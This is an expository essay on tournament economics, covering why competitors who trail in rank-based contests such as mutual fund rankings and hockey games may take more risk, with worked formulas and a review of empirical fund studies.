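# Tournament Incentives and Risk-Taking by Competitors Who Are Behind

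## What it means to be rewarded by rank

In economics, a tournament is any contest that rewards competitors for their rank rather than their absolute performance. Examples include an Olympic final and the competition among a company's vice-presidents to become president. Competitors decide how hard to try and often how much risk to take. Much of the research on risk-taking in tournaments starts from the conjecture that a competitor who is behind will gamble more than one who is ahead, because a wider range of possible results gives a better chance of catching up. Economists have looked for this behaviour mostly among investors and athletes. Developers now also rank AI systems against one another, on leaderboards and in live competitions, and the conjecture may or may not hold there.

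Two cases recur in the literature. In the first, a mutual fund manager finds in June that her fund has earned less than the median rival, and she has six months to move up before the year-end rankings appear. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) examined 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that mid-year losers increased their funds' volatility in the rest of the year more than mid-year winners did, though later researchers have disputed this result. In the second, an ice hockey team trails by one goal with two minutes left, and its coach can replace the goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, which leaves the net empty.

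The manager and the coach both know their interim rank, which is a competitor's position before the contest ends. Both are trailing competitors, and whoever is ahead at that point is the leader. The gap is the difference in score between two competitors at a given moment, which is one goal for the coach and perhaps three percentage points of return for the manager. Spread is how widely possible outcomes vary around their average. Statisticians measure it by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a result from that average. If two funds both return 5% a year on average, but one swings between large gains and large losses while the other barely moves, the first has the wider spread.

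*The 'choke factor'* (Genakos, 2017), an article on Olympic-level weightlifters and divers, describes rewards that organisers fix in advance and concentrate at the top. Under such prizes, falling from fortieth place to sixtieth reduces a competitor's reward only slightly, while rising from tenth to first increases it greatly. As early as 1902, the statistician Francis Galton proposed dividing a race's purse between first and second place in proportion to each runner's expected margin over the third finisher. If speeds follow a bell curve, this rule gives the winner about three times as much as the runner-up.

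### Why an employer would pay for rank

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, gave the standard economic argument for paying people by rank. They consider an employer who cannot easily see how hard anyone works. If the employer could, a wage for effort would do. If output is easy to count, as it is for a salesman, the employer can pay by the piece. An executive's contribution is much harder to measure, but the employer may still be able to tell which of two executives did better.

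In their model two workers compete, and each one's output is the sum of a part the worker controls (skill or effort, acquired at a cost) and luck. The one with more output receives a prize W₁, the other a smaller prize W₂, and the margin makes no difference. Each worker adds effort until the cost of a little more equals what it brings in:

marginal cost of effort = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

Here g(0) is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two workers' luck. It is roughly the likelihood that luck leaves them almost level, so that slightly more effort decides the contest. A larger gap between the prizes increases effort. Competition among employers sets that gap so that the marginal cost of effort equals the value of what it produces, and a piece rate leads to the same level of effort. The two schemes are therefore equally efficient for workers who are indifferent to risk.

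The case for rank depends on conditions outside that benchmark. Ranking workers can cost less than measuring their output, since an ordering takes less information than an exact score. Bad luck that hits everyone at once, such as a weak year for the whole firm or a supervisor who marks all staff too harshly, changes everybody's pay under a piece rate but cancels out in a comparison between two workers. However, the comparison also exposes each worker to the rival's private luck as well as his own, so ranking lowers the risk in pay only when shared luck varies more than private luck. Lazear and Rosen concede that a fixed standard exposes workers to less risk than an opponent does when shared shocks and measurement error are small.

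Their model also explains a puzzle about executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, far more than their skills could improve in a day. Lazear and Rosen treat the president's salary as the first prize in a contest, and it mainly motivates the people still competing for it.

### What the argument leaves out

In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers compete for a single period and commit their effort before anyone has a score, so no worker is ever behind or has an interim rank to react to. Workers also cannot choose the spread of their own output. Lazear and Rosen acknowledge this in a footnote, adding that the omission makes no difference when workers are indifferent to risk, while risk-averse workers would tend to be too cautious.

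The first half of that footnote looks reasonable, since two equal competitors who work equally hard each win half the time, whatever the spread. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) let the competitors choose both their effort and their spread, and found that the only equilibrium combines excessive risk with little effort. We can see why from the formula above. More luck makes a near-tie less likely, which lowers g(0) and therefore the return to effort.

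Suppose that each unit of output is worth 1 to the firm, that effort e costs a worker e²/2, and that each worker's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The efficient prizes are then about 1.89 and 0.11, and each worker puts in effort of 1. If both workers double the standard deviation of their luck while the prizes stay the same, effort drops to 0.5. Each still wins half the time and expects a prize of 1, but the cost of effort falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The workers are better off, while the firm pays 2 in prizes for total output worth 1.

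In Hvide's model, workers take risks so that they can work less, and neither worker is behind. The idea that a competitor's position affects risk-taking goes back to Bronars (1986). *Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) credits him with the first analysis of risk as a strategic choice in tournaments. In his version, the contest unfolds in sequence, and the trailing player tends to choose the high-risk strategy to catch up, while the leader chooses the low-risk one to protect the lead.

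That pattern is less secure than its frequent repetition suggests. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) presents a two-period model with more than two funds, in which every fund starts with maximum risk and only the leader makes any strategic adjustment afterwards. Competitors' beliefs can also disrupt the pattern. Jacober and Santos-Pinto model two equally able players who each overrate themselves. If they do so by enough, each thinks he is the favourite and plays safe, whereas both would have gambled if they had judged their abilities accurately. Competitors act on the position they believe they hold, so an observer who knows only the true scores may predict the wrong choice.

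### A losing bet that is worth taking

Hockey is the clearest example of why a trailing competitor might want a bet that loses on average. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) uses scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team has about a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. A team that swaps its goalkeeper for an extra attacker raises its own chance to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%. The table applies those rates to a team one goal down with two minutes left, and covers play until the next goal or the final whistle.

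| What happens next | Goalkeeper stays | Goalkeeper comes off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trailing team scores and draws level | 7% | 17% |
| Opponent scores and leads by two | 7% | 37% |
| Nobody scores; defeat by one goal | 85% | 46% |
| Average change in goal difference | 0 | −0.20 |

(Percentages are rounded. A team that falls two behind could in principle still recover, which the table ignores.)

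Pulling the goalkeeper loses a team a fifth of a goal on average, but the league awards points for results, and a team gets none whether it loses by one goal or two. The extra 30 percentage points of risk of falling further behind in the second row therefore barely hurt the team, while its chance of drawing level more than doubles. Asness and Brown add that a team trying to maximise its goal difference over a season should never pull its goalkeeper.

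The same move would be foolish at a level score. The team would then have a 17% chance of going ahead and a 37% chance of falling behind, and falling behind would now leave it worse off. So the value of the gamble depends on the team's position and on how the rules treat a heavy defeat. Asness and Brown compare the trailing team to the holder of a call option, a contract that gives the right to buy a share at a set price before a set date. If the share trades well below that price and the date is close, the holder will gain nothing if the share stays put and can lose no more than the contract if it collapses. She would therefore prefer the share's price to vary more, even if its average return were lower.

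Rank-based rewards don't always limit how much a competitor who is behind can lose. A hockey team that loses by four goals plays again two days later, but a fund manager who finishes last may face a serious dismissal risk (the chance of losing one's job, or one's place in the contest, after finishing low). The chance of catching up also matters, and it depends on the size of the gap compared with the spread of results a competitor can produce.

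### Other reasons to gamble

A person who raises the stakes after a bad start may have no interest in rank. Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, studied proprietary traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, who deal on their own or their firm's account. The traders regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon to recover from morning losses. Those with losses bought contracts at higher prices, and sold them at lower prices, than had prevailed before. Coval and Shumway attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. The trader wants to get back to zero by the end of the day, which need not have anything to do with how his colleagues did that morning.

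People can also have a motive to take risks when they have no rival and no loss to recover. Suppose a trader keeps a fifth of any profit, bears no part of any loss, and is offered a coin flip that wins 100 or loses 120. The flip loses 10 on average, but the trader expects to gain 10, while the people whose money he is using expect to lose 20. He should accept whether he is first or last, up or down on the year.

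Economists class this as moral hazard, the problem that arises when someone makes decisions whose bad consequences fall on others. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) list moral hazard and the difficulty of designing good incentives as one of two main explanations for excessive risk-taking, and they include tournament models such as Hvide's under it. That grouping is sensible for their purposes, since in both situations rational people respond to a badly designed reward, but it blurs an important difference in who bears the loss when a gamble fails. The hockey coach's gamble endangers his own team's score. A tournament need not involve harm to others, meaning damage from a risky choice that falls on people other than the competitor who made it, but it often does. The fund manager who chases a place in the December table is betting with her investors' savings, so she may have both the tournament motive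 and the trader's free bet.

The three motives predict different behavior when a competitor is making money but trailing her rivals, or losing money but ahead of them. Suppose one manager's fund is up 8% by the end of June in a booming market, where the median rival is up 15%. In another year, a second manager's fund is down 5% in a slump, where the median rival is down 12%. If rank motivates them, the first manager gambles and the second protects her position. If they want to win back losses, the second gambles and the first, who has none, plays safe. If both share in gains and are shielded from losses, both gamble, and their June rankings don't help predict who will gamble more.

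Even this comparison relies on the questionable assumption that people count their losses from zero. The first manager may feel her seven-point gap to the median as a loss, and then she will gamble as the tournament motive predicts, with or without a prize. Returns alone cannot separate the two explanations. Someone would have to remove the prize and see whether she still gambles, which is easy enough in a laboratory but close to impossible with real funds.

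## When extra risk raises the chance of winning

Pulling the goalkeeper can help a trailing hockey team even though it worsens the team's goal difference on average. A short formula shows when a similar risk helps in other contests.

### The catch-up formula

Suppose that Ann trails Ben by d points. Over the rest of the contest, Ann's score minus Ben's will come to some amount, and she wins if that amount exceeds d. Suppose also that it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average m and standard deviation s. Then

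chance that Ann wins = Φ((m − d)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is one half, Φ(−1) is about 16% and Φ(−2) is about 2%. The fraction in brackets measures how far Ann's average result falls short of what she needs, in units of the spread. If m is less than d, the fraction is negative, and a larger s brings it closer to zero and raises her chance. If m is more than d, so that she expects to finish ahead, a larger s lowers her chance. If m equals d, she wins half the time whatever the spread.

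Take a gap of two points.

| What Ann does | m | s | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carries on as before | 0 | 1 | 2.3% |
| Doubles the spread | 0 | 2 | 15.9% |
| Doubles the spread, losing half a point on average | −0.5 | 2 | 10.6% |
| Doubles the spread, losing two points on average | −2 | 2 | 2.3% |

The wider spread therefore improves Ann's chance of winning if it lowers her average score by less than two points, the full size of the gap. However, as long as she expects to fall short, no spread can raise her chance above one half.

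Extra spread helps most at intermediate gaps. If Ann is 0.2 points behind, doubling the spread from 1 to 2 raises her chance of winning from 42% to 46%. If she is 1.4 points behind, it raises her chance from 8% to 24%. If she is six points behind, it raises her chance from almost zero to 0.1%, so a competitor who is that far behind has little to gain by gambling.

The chance of catching up also depends on the time left. If results in different weeks are independent, the spread grows with the square root of the time remaining. A fund manager who trails by two points in June, with a spread of 2 over the next six months, has a 15.9% chance of catching up. If she still trails by two points when a quarter of that time remains, the same portfolio has a spread of 1, and her chance falls to 2.3%.

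Competitors may wait until late in the contest to take a gamble that loses on average. In a 2011 version of *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton give the example of a golfer who tries to reach the green of a par-5 hole in two strokes, which makes a bogey (one stroke over par) much more likely. The shot loses on average, so the golfer saves it for the end of the tournament. They argue that if risk doesn't lower the average result, trailing competitors will already be taking as much as they can from the start, so they can't add more later. In their framework, trailing competitors increase their risk late in the contest only if risk lowers the average result or if ability differs. If ability differs, an able manager plays safe until a luckier rival gets ahead of her.

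A moderate gamble can also be better than an extreme one when extra risk lowers the average score. Suppose a spread of s lowers Ann's average score by s²/8 points, which matches the half point in the table. Her best spread is then 4 when she trails by two points and 2 when she trails by half a point. In *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) advise a contestant to maximise variability in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one. A weak position can come from low ability, a heavy handicap or poor earlier results. They also find that an intermediate level is best in some cases when the contestant's position is middling.

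### How many competitors win

Only one of Ann and Ben can win, so Ann needs only to beat Ben. In a larger contest, a contestant needs to reach the lowest score that earns a prize, which depends on how many prizes there are. In *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004) find that when a contest rewards a fixed proportion of entrants, a contestant should choose a riskier distribution of results if fewer than half of the entrants win, and a less risky one if more than half do.

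Under the catch-up formula, extra risk raises a competitor's chance of a prize when the cutoff is above her expected score and lowers it when the cutoff is below. In a contest that rewards the top tenth, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above an average competitor's expected score. If she doubles the standard deviation of her score and the cutoff doesn't move, it is only 0.64 of the new standard deviations above her expected score, and her chance of a prize rises from 10% to about 26%. If 80% of entrants win instead, the cutoff is 0.84 standard deviations below her expected score, and doubling the standard deviation cuts her chance from 80% to about 66%.

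An average competitor can be behind in one contest and ahead in another with the same score. A fund manager at the median is behind if new investors reward only the top fifth of funds. If her employer plans to dismiss the bottom fifth and treat everyone else alike, she is ahead and should avoid risk. Many managers face both cutoffs at once, which is one reason interim rank alone may not predict how much risk they will take.

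These percentages assume that only one competitor changes her strategy. If every entrant doubles her spread, the cutoff moves outward too, a tenth of them still win, and nobody's odds improve. Gaba and colleagues show that when few entrants win, a riskier distribution is still each contestant's best choice, whatever the others do. Everyone therefore gambles, and scores vary widely.

### Copying and differing

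The spread in the catch-up formula is the spread of the difference between two competitors' results. It depends on how much each result varies, and also on whether the two vary together:

s² = a² + b² − 2rab

Here a and b are the standard deviations of Ann's and Ben's results, and r is the correlation between those results, which is 1 when they move exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated.

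Suppose Ann trails by one point, a and b both equal 1, and neither competitor expects to gain on the other. If their results are unrelated, s is 1.41 and Ann has a 24% chance of winning. If the correlation is 0.9, s falls to 0.45 and her chance falls to 1.3%. If the correlation is 1, she has no chance. Ben can therefore protect his lead by taking the same risks as Ann, without reducing his own risk.

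In races between two boats, the leading boat can turn whenever the trailing boat turns, which sailors call covering. Both boats then sail in the same wind, so any shift helps or hurts them equally. The leading crew may even follow the other boat onto a slower course, since it only needs to stay in front. The trailing crew has to separate from the leader, and may prefer a slightly worse course to a good one that the leader is also sailing.

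In the 2024 version of *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton apply similar reasoning to funds. In their model, trailing managers take only idiosyncratic risk, which is specific to one fund's holdings. If a trailing manager took more systematic risk, which comes from movements in the whole market, the leader could take the same amount and preserve the lead. Gaba and colleagues reach a related conclusion for contests with many entrants, where a competitor should act differently from the others if few win and similarly to them if many do.

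A trailing competitor can also make the gap with the leader more variable by taking less risk. Suppose Ben's money is in the stock market and Ann trails him by one point. If Ann holds the same shares, she cannot catch up. If she sells them and holds cash, she takes the lead if the market falls by more than one point. If the market has no expected gain and a standard deviation of one point, selling raises her chance of winning from zero to 15.9%. An economist who looked only at the volatility of Ann's fund, which falls to zero, would conclude that she had become cautious.

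### When the leader responds

The results so far are for a leader who is passive, apart from copying. They change when he chooses his own risk based on what he expects his rivals to do.

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton start with two managers of equal ability who care only about finishing first. Each chooses how much risk to take, from zero up to some maximum, and their risks are independent. The leader always chooses zero and the trailing manager always chooses the maximum, however small the lead. Extra risk would sometimes let the leader win when his rival did well, but it would more often make him lose a contest he would otherwise have won. The result depends on the maximum, because without one the trailing manager could take enough risk to win almost half the time, however far behind he was.

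Adding a third manager changes the leader's choice, because the leader now has to beat the better of two risk-takers. Suppose the two trailing managers are level with each other and each has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the leader's chance of winning if he takes no risk and if he takes as much risk as they do.

| Lead | Trailing rivals | Leader takes no risk | Leader takes equal risk |
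| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 | 62% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 38% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 76% |
| 1 | 2 | 71% | 63% |

Against two rivals, a leader who is ahead by only 0.3 should gamble too, because one of them will usually overtake him if he plays safe. With a lead of 1 he should play safe. Chen and his colleagues prove that a leader should always play safe if his lead exceeds the median of the best rival's result, the level that the best rival has an even chance of beating. If the rivals are level with each other, the lead must exceed about 0.5 against two of them, 1.5 against ten and 2.5 against a hundred.

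The chance to protect a large lead also explains why every manager in this model starts with maximum risk. Only the leader can benefit from playing safe later, so they all want to lead. Anderson's *Ranking games and gambling* models managers who repeatedly choose between picking stocks and tracking the market and are paid according to their final rank. In equilibrium, the distribution of final rewards has a negative skew, meaning a long tail of poor results. One would expect this if managers gamble while behind and stop once ahead.

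Other two-manager models differ on who takes more risk. *Mutual Fund Tournament* (Goriaev, Palomino and Prat, 2000) models two managers who are indifferent to risk and care only about their ranking. It also finds that the trailing manager has a reason to increase risk late in the year. This is because any increase in one manager's chance of finishing first reduces the other's, so variation that helps the trailing manager hurts the leader.

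Taylor (2003) also used two managers and concluded that the leader is more likely to gamble. Hallahan and Faff summarise the reasoning in *Tournament Behavior in Australian Superannuation Funds*. If managers compete against a fixed benchmark such as a share index, those behind gamble and those ahead hold the index to lock in their lead. If they compete against each other, the leader expects the trailing manager to gamble and does the same to stay in front. The trailing manager foresees this and holds the index instead.

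That explanation seems incomplete, since a leader who expected his rival to hold the index would hold it too. Each manager has to guess the other's choice, because the leader wants to match it and the trailing manager wants to differ. A simplified game shows why the leader might still gamble more often. Ben leads Ann by one point, and each must put everything either in cash or in the same share fund. The fund beats cash by half a point on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If they make the same choice, Ben wins. He wins 77% of the time if he holds shares and Ann holds cash, but only 60% if it is the other way round.

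Both managers have to randomise, because each would be at a disadvantage if the other could predict their choice. In equilibrium, Ben holds shares 64% of the time and Ann 36% of the time. A wrong guess hurts Ben less when he holds shares, which usually do better than cash, so he leans towards shares, and Ann leans towards cash to avoid matching him. If shares had no advantage over cash, each of them would choose shares half the time. The leader takes more risk here because of two assumptions. The managers can take only one kind of risk, which the leader can copy, and that risk pays off on average.

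Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, reach the same conclusion with a different model. Their model has too many fund managers for each to watch the others, and each compares her return with the industry average. The flow-performance relation, which is how much new money investors give a fund for each level of past return, is convex, meaning that each additional point of outperformance attracts more money than the one before. A manager therefore gains more from beating the average by a wide margin than she loses from missing it by the same margin, so she wants to be as far as possible from the average, in either direction. She can hold a stock or a riskless bond, but she cannot profit from a fall in the stock's price by selling it short.

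Suppose every manager began the year with 100, and the industry now averages 100 with half its money in the stock. If the stock rises by 10%, the average fund gains 5. A leader with 110 gains 11 in the stock, 6 more than the average, and nothing in the bond, 5 less than the average, so she gets further from the average by holding the stock. A trailing manager with 90 gains 9 in the stock, only 4 more than the average, and nothing in the bond, again 5 less, so she gets further from the average by holding the bond. Leaders therefore hold the riskier asset.

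The margins in this example are thin, and a dislike of risk can outweigh them. Basak and Makarov solve a version in which a return ten points above the average brings in 50% more money. There the result holds only for managers whose relative risk aversion is below about 1.2. Relative risk aversion is a standard measure of how much average return a person would give up to avoid variation, and Basak and Makarov treat an average of three as realistic. More cautious managers choose almost the same portfolio whatever their interim performance. If flows are instead flat until a fund beats the average by ten points and then rise steeply, the threshold goes up to about five. The result therefore depends on exactly how flows respond to performance.

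The short-sale ban is realistic for mutual funds. Basak and Makarov cite evidence that 70% of them prohibit short sales and that only 3% of the rest sell short. When they lift the ban, leaders still take more risk if the convexity of flows dominates. For more cautious managers, risk may not depend on performance, or may decline as performance improves.

These models conflict less than they appear to. In all of them, a trailing manager seeks results that differ from her competitors', but the models differ in how she can get them. In the model of Chen and his colleagues, she can always take a risk of her own, so her volatility stays high. In Basak and Makarov's model, she has only two assets to choose from, and the riskless one moves her further from the average. Judged by volatility alone, only the first manager would appear to be gambling.

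Basak and Makarov analysed two managers who react to each other. When one is well ahead, either may shift toward the other's portfolio or away from it. When they are close, they gamble in opposite directions. There can be several equilibria, and each manager's policy depends on the other's attitude to risk, so a manager's own rank and character are not enough to predict her choice.

### When risk replaces effort

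The catch-up formula treats m, the average amount Ann gains on Ben, as fixed. In most contests Ann can raise m by working harder, and the spread affects how much that work improves her chance of winning. In Hvide's model, competitors gamble because more luck makes a near-tie less likely, which makes extra work less useful and lets them both work less.

That reasoning applies when the competitors start level. If one of them has a lead of d, effort depends on how likely luck is to almost exactly cancel the lead, and extra spread can make this more likely. Suppose the prizes differ by 1 and effort e costs e²/2. If the competitors are level, doubling the spread s from 1 to 2 cuts each one's effort from 0.40 to 0.20. If they are two points apart, it raises each one's effort from 0.05 to 0.12. When s is 1, a gap of two points is nearly impossible to close, so neither competitor has much reason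 to work. Extra risk makes the gap easier to close, which gives both more reason to work. Hvide's worry therefore matters most in close contests, where the spread already exceeds the gap.

Jacober and Santos-Pinto separate two effects of a risk choice, using terms that Kräkel and Sliwka introduced in 2004. The likelihood effect is the change in a competitor's chance of winning, and the effort effect is the change in how hard the competitor will work. For evenly matched competitors, the likelihood effect is zero and only the effort saved by taking more risk matters. For competitors who wrongly think they are well ahead, the likelihood effect outweighs that saving, so they choose low risk. Unless their overconfidence is extreme, they also work harder than rational competitors would, because low risk makes the outcome depend more on effort.

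Top-heavy prizes, which give most of the reward to a few top places, don't necessarily reduce effort when competitors can also choose their risk. In *Choosing Your Own Luck* (2025), Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin let contestants choose both their effort and the distribution of luck that affects their output. For a wide variety of cost functions, they find that giving the whole prize budget to the top performer produces the most effort. Kim and colleagues take the freedom to choose risk for granted and ask how an organiser should divide the prizes, so their result doesn't contradict Hvide's.

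### What the argument needs

A trailing competitor gains from taking extra risk only if her reward depends on rank, she can choose how much risk to take, she knows roughly where she stands, and falling further behind would not leave her much worse off.

If Ann earned a fixed amount per point, with no reward for rank, and were indifferent to risk, she should reject the wider spread in the first table. It more than quadruples her chance of beating Ben, but it lowers her average by half a point. The number of prizes also matters, because a competitor who trails the leader may still be comfortably above the cutoff for a prize.

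A competitor who is behind must be able to choose a risk whose results can differ from the leader's. A manager who may hold only the leader's portfolio cannot catch up, and one who has taken maximum risk since January cannot add more. If every available gamble greatly lowers the average result, staying put may give the better chance of winning under the formula. For Ann, a spread of 2 does not make up for an average loss of three points.

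Ann must also have some idea of d and m. A hockey coach can see the gap on the scoreboard but has to estimate how likely each team is to score, and an overconfident coach will get m wrong. Ann also has to guess what Ben holds to tell whether a portfolio will set her apart from him.

The harm from falling further behind is easiest to overlook, because the catch-up formula includes only the chance of winning. A fund manager who falls further behind may lose her job, and Qiu (2003), in *Termination Risk, Multiple Managers and Mutual Fund Tournaments*, reports evidence that this danger restrains managers' risk-taking.

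Suppose Ann trails by two points and will lose her job if she drops one more point behind. Doubling her spread from 1 to 2 raises her chance of winning by 13.6 percentage points, but it raises her chance of dismissal by 15, from 15.9% to 30.9%. The gamble is worthwhile only if she values the prize at least 10% more than the job. If she would lose the job only after dropping four more points, the same gamble adds 2.3 percentage points to her chance of dismissal, and she should take it unless she values the job more than about six times as much as the prize.

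## Fund managers who are behind at midyear

A manager who trails in June has more reason to gamble if she would lose little by finishing even lower. In the 1970s and 1980s, the companies that ran US share funds lost very little when a trailing fund fell further behind.

A fund company earns a yearly percentage of the assets it manages. Keith Brown and Laura Starks, two of the three economists who wrote the 1996 study of midyear losers, put the usual fee at 0.25% to 0.60% in *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry* (strategy+business). The company therefore earns more when new investors arrive, and many investors choose a fund by its recent returns. Magazines publish yearly rankings, and a fund's rank affects how much money it attracts the following year, so each calendar year works like a tournament.

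### How investors reward past returns

Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, measured the relation between performance and flows for 690 US equity funds between 1971 and 1990. They calculated each fund's net flow, its growth beyond what its own returns produced. A fund that starts the year with $100 million, earns 10% and ends with $125 million has a net flow of 15%. They then ranked each fund against others with the same objective, such as aggressive growth, and estimated how rank affected the next year's flow, allowing a different slope for each fifth of the ranking.

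A fund that climbed five percentiles within the top fifth drew in extra money worth 8.4% of its assets. The same climb elsewhere in the ranking brought in between nothing and 1.4%, and among the worst performers rank made almost no difference. The average fund in 1990 held $272 million. By these estimates, rising from the 80th to the 90th percentile would bring it about $46 million, which would earn about $230,000 a year in fees at 0.5%, while falling from the 20th to the 10th would lose it almost no money.

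The company that sold the data had deleted most funds that closed, which could have distorted this result. But Sirri and Tufano had records of the 58 funds that closed between 1987 and 1990. When they counted each closure as a loss of all the fund's money, the relation among poor performers remained weak.

Sirri and Tufano explain the pattern by the effort it takes to choose a fund. In 1994 the average account held about as much as a new car cost, and most households have neither the training nor the time to compare hundreds of funds, so they notice the ones that advertise and appear in the press. The link between performance and flows was strongest among funds with high fees, which they treat as a sign of heavier marketing.

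Sirri and Tufano compare the fund company to the holder of a call option, as Asness and Brown do with the trailing hockey team. But by Sirri and Tufano's estimates, some trailing funds have more reason to gamble than others. Suppose a manager can either accept a guaranteed percentile or take a gamble with equal odds of moving her 20 percentiles up or down. The table applies their slopes to her choice. Each figure shows how much her fund's flow, as a share of assets, would exceed the lowest-ranked fund's.

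| Expected finish | Flow if she plays safe | Average flow if she gambles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30th percentile | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 50th percentile | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| 70th percentile | 8.2% | 15.3% |
| 80th percentile | 8.8% | 25.1% |

The gamble raises average flow most for managers close to the edge of the top fifth. A manager at the median gains nothing from it, because neither outcome takes her into the region where investors respond strongly. If the gamble moved her 40 percentiles instead, her average flow would rise from 4.8% to 12.8%. The differences among the four lower slopes may be due to chance, so the first two rows deserve little weight.

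Funds that took more risk also tended to receive lower flows. The standard deviation of monthly returns averaged about 5%, and an increase of one percentage point was associated with a fall of about 1% in flows, though that estimate is only marginally significant.

### Losers, winners and the volatility ratio

Brown and colleagues used the median as their dividing line. Their data go back to 1976, but the tournaments they describe are the twelve calendar years from 1980 to 1991. For each fund in each year, they calculated its return from January to July and the ratio of its volatility after midyear to its volatility before. A fund whose monthly returns had a standard deviation of 4% in the first part of the year and 5% in the rest has a ratio of 1.25.

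A fund was a loser if its return was below the median and a winner if it was above. Its ratio was high if it exceeded the median ratio for all funds and low otherwise. Comparing each ratio with the median allows for changes in the whole market, since half the funds still have low ratios if every fund's volatility doubles in the autumn.

Here are eight invented funds.

| Fund | Return by July | Volatility before | Volatility after | Ratio |
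| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 14% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1.00 |
| B | 12% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0.90 |
| C | 10% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 1.20 |
| D | 9% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0.80 |
| E | 6% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 1.10 |
| F | 5% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.30 |
| G | 3% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| H | 1% | 5.0% | 5.75% | 1.15 |

Funds A to D are winners and E to H are losers. The four highest ratios belong to C, E, F and H, which gives this two-by-two table:

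| | High ratio | Low ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losers | 3 | 1 |
| Winners | 1 | 3 |

If midyear rank had no effect on risk, we would expect two funds in each cell, or 25% of the total. Three losers with high ratios are weak evidence of a tournament effect. There are 70 ways to assign four high ratios among eight funds, and in 17 of them at least three go to losers, so chance alone would produce a result at least this strong 24% of the time.

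With more funds, a much smaller imbalance is hard to attribute to luck. Suppose 27% of 1,000 observations, each of one fund in one year, are losers with high ratios. Chance would produce a percentage that large less than 1% of the time. This calculation treats the observations as independent, although funds that own the same stocks tend to become more or less volatile together.

Brown and colleagues found the predicted imbalance over the full twelve years, and it was much stronger in the last six years and the last three. They link the change to the growth of the industry and to investors' increasing awareness of fund performance. Brown and Starks add that the press began to pay more attention to relative performance in the mid-1980s. The timing fits a tournament that became more intense, though other changes in the industry over the same years could also explain it.

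Both splits are at the median, so one cell determines the other three. If three of the four losers have high ratios, only one of the four winners can. The same table would appear whether losers had taken more risk or winners had taken less. Brown and Starks expected both, since a winner may want to lock in a lead. In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen and his colleagues argue that winners cause the pattern by cutting their risk.

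A Federal Reserve paper, *Compensation Incentives and Risk Taking Behavior*, gives some support to that reading. Among growth and growth-and-income funds from 1976 to 1993, losing managers took excess risk only early in the period, while winning managers reduced risk towards the end of the year only in the later years. These results can fit with the finding that the tournament effect grew, because more cautious winners would have made the two-by-two table more lopsided even as losers stopped taking excess risk.

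Researchers have since run the test in other countries, including the UK (Jans and Otten, 2005, *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*). Several have questioned the volatility ratio itself.

### Holdings in September and December

A fund's volatility measures its realised risk, the variation in its results, which depends on both the manager's decisions and how turbulent markets turn out to be. Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, looked at the shares that funds owned, which are better evidence of intended risk, the risk a manager chose. For example, a manager who sells shares in an electricity company in October and buys shares in a volatile technology company has chosen more risk, whatever happens to either share afterwards.

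Chevalier and Ellison first estimated how flows into growth and growth-and-income funds depended on performance between 1982 and 1992. They used a semiparametric model, which estimates the shape of the curve from the data instead of assuming a straight line or a fixed number of slopes. One can use such a curve to work out whether a more variable final quarter would raise or lower a fund's expected flow, given its return so far that year. A fund has a reason to add risk where the curve bends upwards and to reduce it where the curve flattens out.

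They then compared each fund's share portfolio in September with its portfolio in December. Funds had changed the riskiness of their portfolios in the directions the curve implied. Sirri and Tufano cautiously cite the result as "some evidence" of such behaviour late in the year.

This test is more specific than a split at the median because it predicts which funds should add risk and which should reduce it. It also avoids the problem that a fund's volatility can change without any decision by its manager. But share portfolios don't include cash, and a manager can make her fund safer by holding more of it. Managers sometimes adjust their portfolios before the end of the year so that investors see successful shares in the published list. These trades could change the measured risk of the December portfolio, although it is hard to see why they would follow the flow curve so closely.

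### Managers' own contracts

The flow-performance relation determines what the fund company earns, but the manager who picks the shares is usually an employee. Investors and the fund's board hire an advisory company, which hires the manager. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, point out that the two contracts reward different things. US law regulates the adviser's fee, which is usually a percentage of assets. If the adviser also receives a performance bonus, it must pay a matching penalty for poor results. Managers' contracts have no such restriction.

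Lee and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ma, Tang and Gómez, who found that more than 98% of managers had some variable pay. For more than 79%, that pay depended on the fund's performance against a stated benchmark, such as a share index. Managers were not penalized for falling short, and at funds that disclosed figures, bonuses could reach three times base salary.

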